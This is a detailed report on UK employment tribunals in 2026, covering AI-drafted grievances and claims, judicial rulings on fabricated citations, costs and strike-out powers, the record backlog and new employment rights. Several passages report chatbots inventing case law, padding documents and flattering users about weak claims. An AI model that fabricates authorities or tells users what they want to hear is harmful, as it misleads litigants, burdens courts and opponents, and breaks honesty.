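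Gallagher's survey is the largest and most recent, and the easiest to misread. Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*, published on 3 December, opens by reporting that one in three employers with rising workplace disputes called AI-written complaints a "significant cause". In the next paragraph, the same employers name AI as a "contributing factor" in bullying, harassment and discrimination disputes. An employer that had ten extra disputes, one of them with an AI-written complaint, could call AI a contributing factor but would be unlikely to call it a significant cause. Without the exact question, the weaker wording is safer to repeat.

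The 33% also leaves out every employer whose disputes had not increased. If half of all 501 employers had seen an increase, the 33% would be about 83 employers, or one in six, and if only a fifth had, it would be 33, or one in 15. The survey also cannot show whether the employees would have complained without AI. An employee who would have written a two-page letter by hand, but asked a chatbot for ten pages instead, has not added to the number of disputes.

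Gallagher sells insurance and advice on workplace risks, and Irwin Mitchell advises employers on grievances, so both benefit when employers are worried. This may have affected what they chose to ask, though it is no reason to think they made up their results. A more useful survey would sample grievances from before and after 2022, record the length of each, and find out how many of its complaints the employer accepted.

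## September 2026: an appeal judge rules on a 300-page argument written with ChatGPT

In an appeal decided on 17 September 2026, a man named Hancox relied on a 300-page, 132,000-word written argument that he had produced with ChatGPT. The limit was 20 pages. The judge, Marcus Pilgerstorfer KC, held that litigants in person must check what AI writes for them, as lawyers must, and warned that judges are likely to reject similar documents.

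Pilgerstorfer was sitting in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals on points of law. Hancox was challenging a tribunal's decision to strike out his claim, according to Employment Cases Update's *Practice and procedure*, which lists the case as *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*. His document was a skeleton argument, which is meant to outline a party's arguments so that the judge can prepare for the hearing. The barrister Gordon Exall put the word "skeleton" in quotation marks when he reported the ruling the same day on his blog, Civil Litigation Brief.

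At 250 words a minute, a judge would need nearly nine hours to read 132,000 words. Twenty pages of the same density would take about 35 minutes.

Judges were already rejecting overlong arguments before this case. In March 2025 the High Court refused to admit a skeleton argument three times the proper length, as Legal Futures reported in *Judge throws out skeleton argument for being three times too long* (2025). Hancox's argument was 15 times the limit. Few people would write 132,000 words by hand for one hearing, but a chatbot can produce them with little effort from the user.

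Employment tribunals have to follow the appeal tribunal's rulings on the law, so Pilgerstorfer's view of the duty to check carries more weight than the remarks of a single employment judge. The 20-page limit applied to an argument on appeal. No fixed limit applies to the document a worker attaches to her claim form, and the care worker's 14-page draft would have been within the limit anyway.

### The duty to check, from Ayinde onwards

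The leading decision on lawyers who cite non-existent cases is the High Court's June 2025 ruling in *Ayinde*. Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, dealt with two cases together. LawCareers.Net's *High Court warns lawyers over AI misuse after fake case-law citations* (2025) reports that in one, the claimants sought £89 million from Qatar National Bank and cited 45 cases, 18 of them invented. Their solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. In the other, a trainee barrister cited five authorities that did not appear to exist. Neither lawyer faced contempt proceedings, but Sharp suggested that senior lawyers may share responsibility when junior colleagues misuse AI, according to Simpson, in *High Court warns lawyers over AI use after 'fake' cases cited*.

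Wiggin's *AI in Court Proceedings* quotes Sharp as saying that the use of AI needs "an appropriate degree of oversight" and has to meet existing professional standards. A lawyer who ignores those standards can lose the right to practise, but Sharp did not tell lawyers to stop using AI.

Lawyers have continued to make the same mistake. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), they did not check the AI's output against the original sources. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026), this happened despite a warning in the tool to be cautious, and nobody escalated or corrected the problem once it came to light. Robert Winspear said in 42BR's *AI in Employment Tribunal*, a podcast by employment barristers, that a junior lawyer's exchanges with the system had run to more than fifty pages.

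A litigant in person has no regulator and no professional duty to the court, but judges have been moving towards one standard of accuracy for everybody. Solicitor News reported that one judge considered false citations equally problematic when they come from a litigant in person, although the sanctions might differ. The judge added that a lawyer who had supplied or reviewed the citations behind the scenes could face contempt proceedings or a referral to a regulator.

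The right standard is not always clear, because a document can pass between lay people and lawyers. *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath* led to another High Court warning about false authorities. The applicant brought her case through a litigation friend, a person who conducts a case for someone who cannot. A solicitor later amended and filed the skeleton argument, according to CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*. Pilgerstorfer's approach avoids some of this difficulty because it requires whoever submits the document to check it.

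The same level of checking is much harder for a worker on her own. She can find out whether a case exists in a minute or two by searching the National Archives' free website for its neutral citation, a standard reference made up of the year, the court and a number. To find out whether a real case supports her argument, she has to read a judgment that may run to 40 pages and understand which parts matter. Nine of the 46 bad citations in the case described earlier were fictitious, so a search for the names would have exposed only about a fifth of the errors.

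### How AI documents went wrong in three tribunal cases

Mr Peters's disability discrimination claim against the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which employs Britain's driving examiners, came before an employment tribunal in September 2025. He had supplied a list of authorities and a second document headed "Case Law", which summarised each case, gave its neutral citation and set out the legal point it was supposed to support, New Law Journal reported. The tribunal found that ChatGPT had fabricated authorities, according to the summary in New Law Journal's *AI grievances demand human judgement* (2026).

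A list like this can mislead more easily than a vague argument, because a complete reference suggests that someone has looked the case up, but the list is also easier to check. Andrew Diver of the law firm Fox & Partners, who wrote about the problem for the journal, said employers must still investigate AI-written grievances fairly, even when they contain invented law. The same reasoning applies to a claim, because if Peters's employer had treated him badly because of a disability, a false citation would not change what it had done.

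In *CX v Secretary of State for Justice*, the judge complained about length and repetition. The case included complaints of discrimination over vegan beliefs and had already reached the remedy stage. CX asked the tribunal to reconsider its remedy decision and sent four documents, including the grounds, a skeleton argument and an "overview". Law Gazette reported that they came to 47 pages.

Employment Judge Annand thought AI appeared to have written CX's documents. She found them long, highly repetitive and in places difficult to understand, asked for the points in a single document in the claimant's "own words", and refused the application. Backhouse Jones' *AI in employment tribunal claims* (2026) called her comments one of the first explicit judicial criticisms of generative AI in employment tribunal litigation. A repetitive 47-page application is a nuisance whoever wrote it, so the reported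 criticism did not depend on proof that CX had used a chatbot.

The third claimant had apparently used ChatGPT to write her witness statement and submissions, then added her own details. The judge found these documents wordy but apparently relevant, while her oral arguments were vague and "not particularly on issue". According to Law Gazette, he had a strong feeling that she was pursuing a claim "she does not understand and cannot personally justify when asked". He accepted that she felt genuinely aggrieved, but ordered her to pay a deposit and £1,000 towards the employer's costs before the case went any further.

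Asking the claimant to explain her case, as this judge did, is a practical test that needs no detection software. It can be unfair, because many people with a good claim become vague when a judge questions them, particularly if they are ill, anxious or speaking a second language. A judge would do better to ask what happened than to ask for the legal argument. The care worker should be able to describe the day she asked for lighter duties, even if she can't define victimisation.

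### Why a witness statement should be in the witness's own words

Under the civil courts' rules, a witness statement should, if practicable, be in the witness's own words, and employment tribunals expect much the same. The judge can test a legal argument against the law, so anyone can write it. But a witness statement is evidence of what one person saw, heard or did, and the judge often has little to test it against except that person's answers to questions.

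Suppose the care worker remembers her manager saying "you're no use to me with that back". A chatbot turns this into "my manager repeatedly subjected me to demeaning comments regarding my disability". The new sentence leaves out the manager's exact words, which would help her most, and adds "repeatedly", which she may not be able to defend. When the employer's barrister asks when the other comments were made, she will seem to have exaggerated, even though she remembered the original remark accurately.

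She could still use the tool with little risk if she wrote the account herself, asked the chatbot to put it in date order, correct the spelling and list anything unclear, and then compared the result with her own version line by line. Lawyers have always helped to draft witness statements, and they too can make a statement sound less like the witness, but a good lawyer asks her what was said instead of supplying it.

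Tribunals have to decide how to treat witness statements written with a chatbot. didlaw's *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement invalidate a claimant's evidence* describes a case about sexual harassment and unpaid wages in which the tribunal took the use of ChatGPT into account when it weighed the evidence. According to Mondaq's copy of the article, the tribunal also recalled the claimant to testify in Greek. This was sensible because the judge could hear the account directly, in a language the claimant could speak freely, without assuming that the polished statement was either true or false.

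The problem is more serious in other tribunals. In October 2026 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, warned that AI-generated evidence could become "an existential threat" to the integrity of those appeals (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*). Employment judges can usually compare a document with more evidence, because the employer will often have its own copy of an email, rota or payslip, but they can't check a claim about an unrecorded remark this way.

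### What a judge can do about a bad document

Employment judges already have several powers against AI-written documents that are false or far too long, and none requires proof that AI wrote them.

| Measure | When a judge can use it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pages or words | When it helps to run the case fairly and efficiently | Each side must still have a fair chance to put its case |
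| Refusal to read an overlong document | When a party has ignored a limit | The judge will often allow a shorter version |
| Deposit order | When an allegation or argument has little reasonable prospect of success | No more than £1,000 for each one, after asking what the party can afford |
| Striking out | For reasons including unreasonable conduct or no reasonable prospect of success | It must be proportionate |
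| Costs order | For unreasonable conduct or a case with no reasonable prospect of success | The judge can take the party's means into account, or make no order |

Limits on length are the simplest response. In *Mr F Dragomir v City Abseiling Limited* (2025), where the claimant had made two applications to strike out and several others, an Employment Tribunal judge restricted each side's written representations to ten pages. From June 2026 the presidents had judges set similar limits for emergency applications. In October Lord Justice Birss, the incoming Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), went further and suggested a strict page limit for litigants in person when they first outline their case. He thought it would help judges who were struggling with AI-drafted claims, according to Rose's *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*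 (2026).

A limit on one document does not stop a party from sending others. After a March 2026 hearing in *AMS vs Scot Group Limited*, an Employment Tribunal case, the claimant sent more than 40 documents dated the same day, at least some of which were apparently duplicates, and another 11 dated three days later. An effective limit would have to cover everything a party sends for a particular purpose, as Annand's request for a single document did.

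A deposit order applies to one weak point rather than the whole claim. A judge could tell the care worker that her victimisation complaint has little reasonable prospect of success and that she must pay £100 to keep it. If she does not pay, the judge strikes out that complaint and the rest of her claim continues. If she pays and then loses for substantially the reasons the judge gave, the tribunal will normally treat her as having acted unreasonably, which makes a costs order more likely. The order also gives her a judge's written view of which complaint is weak and why, which the chatbot did not give her.

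Striking out is the harshest measure, and appeal judges have restricted its use. The usual test for bad conduct comes from a 2004 ruling, *Bolch v Chipman*, and is set out in the Employment Tribunal's *Mr D Niculae vs Bylor Services Limited*. The judge first decides whether the party behaved scandalously, unreasonably or vexatiously, and then whether a fair trial is still possible. Even if it is not, the judge must consider what remedy would be proportionate.

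Suppose the care worker's draft cites four cases that do not exist. A judge might well call that unreasonable, especially if someone had already warned her. But the manager can still give evidence, the rota exists, and the tribunal can ignore the four cases. A fair trial is still possible, so the judge would find it very hard to justify a strike-out on this ground.

Tribunals that skip these steps risk having to start again. In *E Kamphues v Venator Materials UK Ltd*, Judge James Tayler of the Employment Appeal Tribunal found that a tribunal was wrong to strike out a claim because of misconduct without asking whether that was proportionate. In *PP v GG Limited* (2025), the claimant had produced no witness statement and arrived at what should have been the final hearing with a 25-page application. The tribunal struck out the claim, and the appeal tribunal overturned that decision too. An employer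 that wins a quick strike-out can therefore be back at the beginning a year or two later, having also paid for an appeal.

### Why costs orders deter so few people

Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, argued in September 2026 that AI had changed the "economics of litigation". *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026), which reports his remarks, describes a call for judges to use costs orders to restrain AI-generated litigation. These orders suit the civil courts better than employment tribunals, where a judge must find a specific reason to make one and then decide whether it would be fair.

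Costs orders can be substantial for an individual. In *Dr Mohamad Hassan v ABC International Bank Plc*, an employment tribunal judge refused the claimant's application for reconsideration and ordered him to pay £5,881.80 of the bank's costs, excluding VAT. That is nearly three months' gross pay for someone earning £24,000 a year.

Many litigants could not pay this. If the care worker has £400 in the bank and rent due, the judge can take that into account and might order her to pay £500 in instalments. Her employer's solicitor might spend six hours on the application for costs at £250 an hour, so the home would spend £1,500 to recover £500. Many employers would reasonably decide not to apply.

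A costs order also comes only after the employer has paid for its response and the judge has read the document. The threat of one could still deter other claimants, but only if they know about it when they are drafting, and a worker who has never used a tribunal probably won't.

A chatbot may make the threat seem remote even to someone who knows about it. On the 42BR podcast, the barrister Michael Salter described the appeal of a tool that tells users "you've hit the nail on the head" whatever they type. If the care worker believes she has an 80% chance of winning £171,250, she will think her claim is worth about £137,000, and a £1,000 deposit will seem worth paying. She does not consider her realistic prospects, which might be a 60% chance of winning £18,000, because no one has told her about them.

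Deterrence also depends on a claimant knowing she has done something wrong. Someone who copies an invented case from ChatGPT gives the tribunal the same false reference as someone who makes one up, but doesn't mean to mislead it. Appeal judges ruling on costs have long told tribunals not to hold a litigant in person to the standards of a professional. This is fair, and *Cork v Smith* gives another reason for it. If lawyers with training, colleagues and a tool that advised caution could still send out false material, it would be harsh to penalise a care worker for trusting a confident answer.

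Tolerance burdens the employer and whoever is next in the queue. The case for it also weakens once the claimant has been warned. The judiciary's October 2025 guidance already tells judges to explain that litigants are responsible for what they submit. If a judge says this to the care worker at her first case management hearing, and tells her how to look up a neutral citation, she can no longer say she did not know. A second batch of invented cases would then be much better grounds for a costs order than the first.

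For most litigants in person, though, a limit on length is likely to do more good than a penalty. It takes effect before anyone reads the document, it burdens a poor claimant no more than a rich one, and the judge does not have to decide whether the claimant was dishonest. It disadvantages someone with many real incidents to describe, so a judge would need to allow exceptions. It also does not prevent false citations, which can appear even in a two-page document.

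### What 100 entries in a tracker can show

Matthew Lee, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers, keeps a public list of British cases involving suspected or confirmed AI errors and false citations. When he wrote about the first case on 19 February 2025, he knew of only two or three. On 28 October 2026 he added 13 decisions, bringing the list to 100 entries (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

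Employment tribunals accounted for 24% of the entries, more than any other court or tribunal. The First-tier Tribunal, which handles matters such as tax and immigration, had 21%, the High Court 17% and the Upper Tribunal 16%. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had 1%. Lee classed 64% of all entries as involving litigants in person, including lawyers representing themselves and companies without a lawyer. Another 18% involved lawyers or their firms, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

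Lee calls these classifications provisional. His list includes errors that a judge confirmed, errors that a judge or party only suspected, and errors that are disputed. An entry does not establish that anyone used AI or was dishonest. He counts research entries, which are not necessarily separate judgments. *CX* is among the 13 new entries, although the criticism reported by the Law Gazette was about long and repetitive documents. Lee also says he publishes his commentary to promote his practice, but that seems unlikely to distort the count much.

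The list's 24 entries amount to fewer than one for every 2,000 of the 50,000 single claims that tribunals received in 2025/26 alone. False citations may be more common than this suggests, because one reaches the list only if someone notices it, the case gets as far as a published decision, and the judge mentions it there. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 claims contain a false citation and the other side or the judge notices it in half of them. If a tenth of those 500 cases reach a published decision, because the others settle, collapse or end without written reasons, that leaves 50. If the judge mentions the citation in half of those decisions, the list would show 25 of the original 1,000 cases.

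Changes at any of these stages could also raise the total even if people's behaviour stayed the same. After *Ayinde* and the guidance to judges, more people were looking for false citations, and judges had more reason to mention them. The rise from a handful to 100 in 20 months is probably too steep to be explained by this alone, but the list cannot show how much is real growth.

The list also cannot show that employment tribunals have a worse problem than other courts, or that litigants in person make more mistakes than lawyers. Both comparisons need a count of all the documents each group filed, including the accurate ones. Lee warns against using his figures to compare groups. The list is good evidence that the problem persisted after the High Court's warning and that it extends from local tribunals to the Court of Appeal.

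### No general duty to declare AI use

Parties to employment tribunal claims do not generally have to say whether AI wrote a document. The tribunals' rules changed in early 2026, but the amendments reported in LexisNexis' *HIREL Bulletin No 572* (2026) deal with other matters, such as which decisions must go on the public register.

An employer that wants to know whether a claimant used AI can ask her and, if she refuses to answer, apply to the tribunal for an order. The judge will decide whether the information is necessary to dispose of the case fairly, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2025). The law firm expects tribunals to reject a bare "Did you use ChatGPT?" as a fishing expedition, because they are overburdened and will not want another large category of documents. A narrow request tied to a disputed issue has a better chance.

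In the care worker's case, the employer might ask for the page of facts that she typed into the chatbot on the evening she started her claim. If that page mentions three remarks and her witness statement mentions nine, the employer could use the difference to challenge her account. But the request could easily backfire, because if the three remarks appear there word for word, the employer will have helped her prove that she gave the same account soon after her dismissal.

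The civil courts may get formal rules on AI before the employment tribunals do. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has consulted on whether the use of AI in court documents needs regulating. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), has separate chapters on statements of case, skeleton arguments, disclosure, witness statements and expert reports. That division makes sense, because using a chatbot to outline a legal argument raises different problems from using one to set down what a witness remembers. Employment tribunals have their own procedural rules, so changes to the civil rules would not automatically apply to them.

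A judge would learn very little from a declaration that AI was used in a claim form or legal argument, because it would cover both a worker who asked a chatbot to fix her commas and one who asked it for 300 pages. A short statement that the worker has looked up every case she cites, and can explain every complaint she makes, would be more useful. The argument for asking about AI is stronger for witness statements, since the judge needs to know whose account it is.

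Judges have not opposed the use of AI. In November 2026 the High Court let successful litigants in person recover the £1,488 they had spent on a subscription to an AI legal research tool (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*). An employment tribunal claimant could not count on recovering that cost, because even winners there usually bear their own costs. The subscription would also have cost the care worker more than the £1,200 in fees that the Supreme Court struck down in 2017.

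## September to December 2026: 70,000 open claims, new dismissal rights and plans to add capacity

The Ministry of Justice reported on 10 September that tribunals had 70,000 open single claims at the end of June 2026, the most in its published series. They received 14,000 single claims between April and June, up 28% from a year earlier, and closed 6,100, down 6%. At that pace they would need nearly three years to clear the 70,000, even if nobody made another claim.

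The July to September figures were due on 10 December (Young, 2026, *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*), so the June count was still the latest in early December.

New claims fell to 14,000, from 15,000 in the previous quarter, after four consecutive quarterly rises. One small fall is weak evidence that the surge is ending, and 14,000 a quarter is still 56,000 a year. Tribunals would have had to close 2.3 times as many claims as they did to stop the backlog growing.

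The new employment laws cannot explain the record, because the changes most likely to produce claims did not start until October. Only smaller changes, such as paternity leave from the first day in a job, took effect in April, according to the government's timeline, *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026). Harris-Davison (2026), in *Workers' rights overhaul pushes Employment Tribunal to breaking point*, nevertheless wrote that the record came as the reforms "begin to bite".

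Benefits appeals, which go to another tribunal, rose even more sharply, by 55% on the year, while immigration and asylum appeals fell by 21%. Chatbots can help people challenge benefits decisions too, so AI might be one cause of the rise. But the number of appeals also depends on how many decisions officials make and how harsh those decisions are. In American federal courts, the share of people suing over Social Security without a lawyer fell after ChatGPT's release.

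Accounts of waiting times still varied widely. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords on 2 July that tribunals could list most one- and two-day cases in 2026. In March the user group had heard that tribunals were often listing two-day hearings for 2027. Michelle Morgan of the law firm Gardner Leader said in September that some cases outside London had dates as late as December 2029. These accounts may all be accurate, because waiting times differ greatly between a two-day case in a quiet region and a ten-day case in a busy one.

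### More time to claim

Since 1 October 2026, workers have had six months instead of three to bring most tribunal claims. The longer limit applies only if the event behind the claim happened on or after that date, according to the trade union notice *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (CWU Eastern No5 Branch, 2026). A worker whose dismissal took effect on 30 September had until 29 December to claim, while one whose dismissal took effect on 1 October has until 31 March 2027. These dates don't include any extra time allowed while Acas has the case.

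In Scotland, the limit for claims for breach of an employment contract followed a different timetable, because only Scottish ministers can change it. Young gave the date as 9 November.

Supporters of the change think it could prevent some claims. Kate Dearden, the employment minister, told a Commons committee on 23 June that the short limit had led to rushed claims and that some people had missed their chance to claim. A Labour MP who used to practise in the tribunals added that a proper grievance process takes more than three months, so workers had to file a claim to protect their position while the employer was still investigating (Hansard's *Draft Employment Tribunal (Extension of Time Limits) (Miscellaneous Amendments and Transitional Provisions)* (2026)). Under the longer limit, if the care worker's employer took four months to decide her grievance and then gave her what she wanted,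 she would not need to file a claim.

Dearden also expected judges to spend less time deciding whether to accept late claims. But the government's own assessment was that a longer limit would probably add to the pressure on tribunals, though it was uncertain by how much. Hansard's *Employment Tribunal (Extension of Time Limits) (Miscellaneous Amendments and Transitional Provisions) Regulations* (2026) records Lord Hunt, a Conservative peer and partner at DAC Beachcroft, quoting a similar warning from the Lords Constitution Committee. When an opposition MP asked how many extra claims the two sets of regulations would produce, Dearden did not give a number.

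The change could make the next year's statistics misleading. Someone dismissed in October 2026 would previously have had to claim by January, not counting any time at Acas, but can now wait until April. Receipts might therefore drop in early 2027 simply because people are claiming later, and a comparison with the 15,000 claims of early 2026 would make it look as if the surge had ended.

### Unfair dismissal after six months, without a cap

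From 1 January 2027, employees will need six months' service, instead of two years, to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. Anyone who has six months by then gains the right immediately, according to Blake Morgan (2026). The care worker had been at the home for eight months, so the first complaint in her chatbot's draft was wrong in June 2026. She could bring that complaint if the home dismissed her in the same circumstances in January 2027.

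Whether the new rules apply depends on when the employment legally ends, which can be later than the day the employer tells someone to leave. Peninsula's *Regulations made that will bring unfair dismissal changes into force* (2026) explains that the rules can cover a December dismissal if the employer did not give the minimum legal notice. If the home sacked her without notice on 29 December, and the law entitled her to a week's notice, her employment would count as ending on 5 January and she could claim.

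This change may not increase the tribunals' work in proportion to the number of new claims. Some people who would once have had to present a dismissal as discrimination or whistleblowing will be able to bring a simpler standard-track claim instead. Others will add unfair dismissal to the complaints they would have made anyway, which is more likely if they use a chatbot that lists every possible complaint.

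The government is also removing the limit on the compensatory award for unfair dismissal, which covers lost earnings. The limit is currently £123,543 or 52 weeks' pay, whichever is lower. An executive on £300,000 who is out of work for 18 months loses £450,000 but can recover only £123,543. After the change she could seek the full £450,000, so a claim that barely justified her lawyers' fees could become worth bringing.

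Lower-paid workers can also benefit from the limit's removal. For someone earning £24,000 a year, the limit is £24,000, even if an unfair dismissal leaves her out of work for three years. Removing it would make no difference to the care worker, who lost £8,000 before finding another job. Blake Morgan notes concerns that people will expect larger settlements once the limit goes. Chatbots may encourage that, since there will be no legal maximum to rule out a high estimate.

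The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade updated the 2027 dates for other parts of the Act on 22 October, according to its *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026). Protections against "fire and rehire", where an employer dismisses staff and takes them back on worse terms, will now begin in March instead of January, Blake Morgan reports.

### How many extra claims to expect

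An opposition MP told the Commons committee that the business department's economic analysis of January 2026 implied the Act would increase tribunal cases by about 17%. He applied the increase to the backlog of 64,000, but the figure makes more sense as an increase in new claims each year.

Herrington Carmichael, summarising the March user group meeting, said demand was expected to rise by 15% to 20% once the whole Act is in force. The firm mentioned this while describing Acas's workload, so the figure may refer to requests for conciliation, many of which never become claims. The University of Cambridge Faculty of Law gave the highest forecast in May, saying the Act could raise caseloads by up to a third over the coming year. That period includes only the first few months of the new dismissal rights.

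The number of claims each forecast implies depends on the starting year.

| Forecast increase | Extra claims a year, starting from 36,000 (2024/25) | Extra claims a year, starting from 50,000 (2025/26) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5,400 | 7,500 |
| 17% | 6,100 | 8,500 |
| 20% | 7,200 | 10,000 |
| One third | 12,000 | 16,700 |

Single claims rose by 14,000 in 2025/26, before any of the main changes had begun. This was more than the forecast 17% increase would add from either starting point. Officials planning for the Act would therefore have been short of capacity even if they had forecast its effect correctly.

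None of the three published descriptions mentions an allowance for AI. Past changes to employment rights are a poor guide to how many people will use the new ones, because most workers used to learn about a new right slowly, if at all, and can now ask a chatbot. The forecasts could also be too high if employers take more care over dismissals or get rid of unsuitable staff within six months. Blake Morgan says many employers are already shortening probation periods and dealing with poor performance earlier.

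The minister answering questions in the Lords on 2 July said the government was "not entirely sure" why so many more cases were reaching Acas and the tribunals, and needed to find out.

### Which remedies have started

The government and tribunal leaders have begun several measures to increase capacity. Most of the ideas for changing the claims themselves are still proposals.

| Measure | Who is behind it | Position in early December 2026 |
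|---|---|---|
| Up to 55 more judges | Government | Recruiting, to sit from 2027 |
| 34,590 sitting days | Government | Funded for 2026/27 |
| Video by default for many hearings | President for England and Wales | In force since 4 June |
| Fair Work Agency | Government | Running, with more powers due in 2027 |
| More information for Acas before a claim | Government | In force since 26 November |
| AI transcription | Government | Pilot |
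| Task force on resolving disputes | Government | Advising ministers |
| Early screening of weak claims | Opposition peers, Work Rights Centre | Proposed |
| Page limit on the first outline of a case | Lord Justice Birss, for the civil courts | Proposed |
| Compulsory mediation, three tracks and a fee for large claims | Cambridge team | Proposed |
| AI tool to organise claims | Cambridge team | Proposed for evaluation |

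### Judges and the days to use them

Ministers are trying to reduce the backlog mainly through recruitment. New salaried judges were due to start sitting in summer 2026, and up to 55 more are to follow from 2027. The government was also recruiting up to 150 lay members, who can prevent a postponement when a panel is short-staffed but cannot hear a case on their own.

If 55 new judges each sat for 200 days a year, they would add 11,000 sitting days. Tribunals closed about 77 single claims for every 100 sitting days in 2025/26, so the new judges might close roughly 8,500 more claims a year. A 17% rise on the 50,000 claims of 2025/26 would add about the same number, leaving the existing gap between new and closed claims almost unchanged.

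The real number may be lower. The previous recruitment round filled about 70% of its posts. If this round filled the same share, it would produce 39 judges and about 6,000 extra closures. Some of the new judges would replace judges who retire.

New judges also need funded sitting days. A minister told the Lords in June that the 34,590 days for 2026/27 were more than tribunals had used in any of the 12 years to 2024/25. Judges were dealing with fewer claims in most of those years, and a smaller share of the claims were complex. The government plans slightly fewer days, 34,010, for 2027/28, when the new judges should be at work. Unless ministers increase that number, a full recruitment round would mostly change which judges sit rather than add sitting days.

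Closing 56,000 single claims a year at the 2025/26 rate of closures per sitting day would take about 73,000 sitting days, more than double the present allocation. This estimate is rough because most claims end without a full hearing, so closures don't depend only on sitting days. It still suggests that tribunals cannot clear the backlog by recruiting unless cases also become quicker to finish.

### Hearings by video

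The president's guidance for England and Wales made video or telephone the normal choice for many hearings from 4 June 2026. Palmer (2026), in *Increased use of Video Hearings and Electronic Bundles*, lists them:

- case management hearings, by telephone or video
- hearings on preliminary issues, strike-outs, deposits and interim relief
- judicial mediation and other hearings aimed at settlement
- reconsideration and costs hearings
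- short-track claims, such as unpaid wages or holiday pay

Either side can ask for something other than the default, and a judge can depart from it in the interests of justice. The guidance sets no default for final hearings on the standard and open tracks. Tribunals still hope to hold these in person, especially if they last three days or more or depend on disputed evidence.

Video hearings save travel and let judges in quieter regions use otherwise idle time, but the judge still has to read the same documents and hear the same witnesses. The care worker would have her case management hearing by video but would probably still wait for a room and a judge for the final hearing.

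A minister said on 2 July that the existing "virtual region" provides about 2,000 sitting days a year. Nine days earlier, a minister had put the figure at around 20,000. The smaller number is almost certainly right, because the virtual region provided about 1,800 days the previous year and 20,000 would be more than half of all sitting days.

The guidance also standardises electronic bundles, the files of documents for a hearing. The first page must be page 1, even if it is an index, so that the printed page numbers match those in the PDF. This saves a few seconds each time people at the hearing turn to a page. A worker without a lawyer can easily get such rules wrong, but a chatbot can explain them well if she gives it the guidance.

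### Moving disputes away from judges

The government set up the Fair Work Agency on 7 April 2026. The agency enforces the minimum wage and is due to enforce holiday pay and statutory sick pay from 2027. Ministers hope workers will be able to report an employer to the agency instead of bringing a claim and proving it themselves.

This should help people who are owed small sums, but it removes from tribunals the cases that take judges the least time. Suppose the agency dealt with 3,000 pay disputes a year that would otherwise have reached a hearing. If a judge can hear three in a day, tribunals would save 1,000 days, or about 3% of the total. The agency will not take over a disability discrimination claim that needs six days. Ministers are considering whether to give the agency more work later.

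It has also taken over a scheme that penalises employers who do not pay tribunal awards. Many successful claimants do not receive their awards in full. A worker who waits three years for an award should at least get the money, although better enforcement would not shorten the queue and might attract more claims by making a win worth more.

In 2025 the business and justice departments set up their task force on resolving disputes, with members from business, unions, the legal profession and charities. It advises on reforms at every stage from early settlement to enforcement. Lord Hunt asked why ministers had not done this work before creating the new rights. In July another peer asked for a target for cutting the backlog and a date for returning to pre-pandemic waits, but the minister gave neither. Chloe Grant of Bellevue Law told Young that firmer case management and more intervention by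 Acas might help, but that both need money the government does not appear to be offering.

### Screening weak claims early

The general idea of sorting claims has support from people who disagree about most of the other issues. Lord Hunt argued that effective triage would quickly remove claims without merit, which he said hang over small businesses. Lord Fox, for the Liberal Democrats, also supported sorting cases earlier. The Work Rights Centre, which blames the backlog mainly on underfunding, also wants better case management to filter out weak claims, according to Irwin Mitchell.

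They would probably disagree about the details. A legal officer, who can take some routine decisions for a judge, could easily spot a claim that is out of time or an unfair dismissal complaint from someone with three months' service. It is much harder to decide, before anyone has given evidence, whether a manager acted because of a worker's disability. Appeal judges have overturned strike-outs that went too far, and if early screening led to the same mistake, it would add appeals to the backlog.

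Screening also takes time. If a judge spent one hour on each of 50,000 claims and a working day has six hours, screening would take over 8,300 days a year, nearly a quarter of the sitting allocation. It would reduce the total workload only if it saved more than an hour per claim on average. Screening only open-track claims, and only once the employer has responded, would take less time and remove more of the long hearings.

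When a peer asked about triage in July, the minister replied that it was partly Acas's role. Acas can explain the strengths and weaknesses of a case, but it cannot dismiss one. Since 26 November, people have had to give Acas more information when they start early conciliation, according to Littler's *UK*, while the time limit for conciliation remains 12 weeks. A conciliator who knows from the start what a dispute is about can begin useful talks sooner. But if workers use a chatbot to fill in the extra detail, the conciliator may instead receive several pages of legal argument.

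### Shorter claim forms

Neither Birss's suggested page limit for the civil courts nor the June limits on interim relief applications would shorten an ordinary tribunal claim. According to Withers, the Cambridge team would redesign the tribunal's form so that claims are focused from the start.

One way to do this would be to replace the blank space with a row for each incident, giving the date, what happened, who was there and what the worker lost. The care worker would fill in six rows and could tick a box if she thought an incident was connected to her disability or her report about staffing. The judge could decide the legal categories later. The employer's solicitor would then respond to six incidents instead of 14 pages.

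The weakness of such a form is that people leave things out. A worker who omits an incident may later ask to add it, and a judge then has to decide whether to allow it. If many workers did this, tribunals would have shorter claims but more applications to decide.

### The Cambridge team's three tracks

*Reimagining Employment Dispute Resolution and Enforcement*, by Fraser Butlin, Barnard and Menashe, sets out the most ambitious plan. They argue that employment disputes have much in common with family disputes, because the two sides may need to end a relationship decently or keep working together. They would divide claims by value and complexity.

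| Track | Which claims | How the tribunal would handle them |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | Simple claims under £20,000 | Legal officers manage them, with no fee or costs, and a judge steps in only if necessary |
| Middle value | Up to two years' earnings | An early independent view of the merits, limited evidence and no more than five days of hearing |
| High value | More than two years' earnings, or at the claimant's request | Rules like the High Court's, a fee based on the claim's value, and the loser generally pays the winner's costs |

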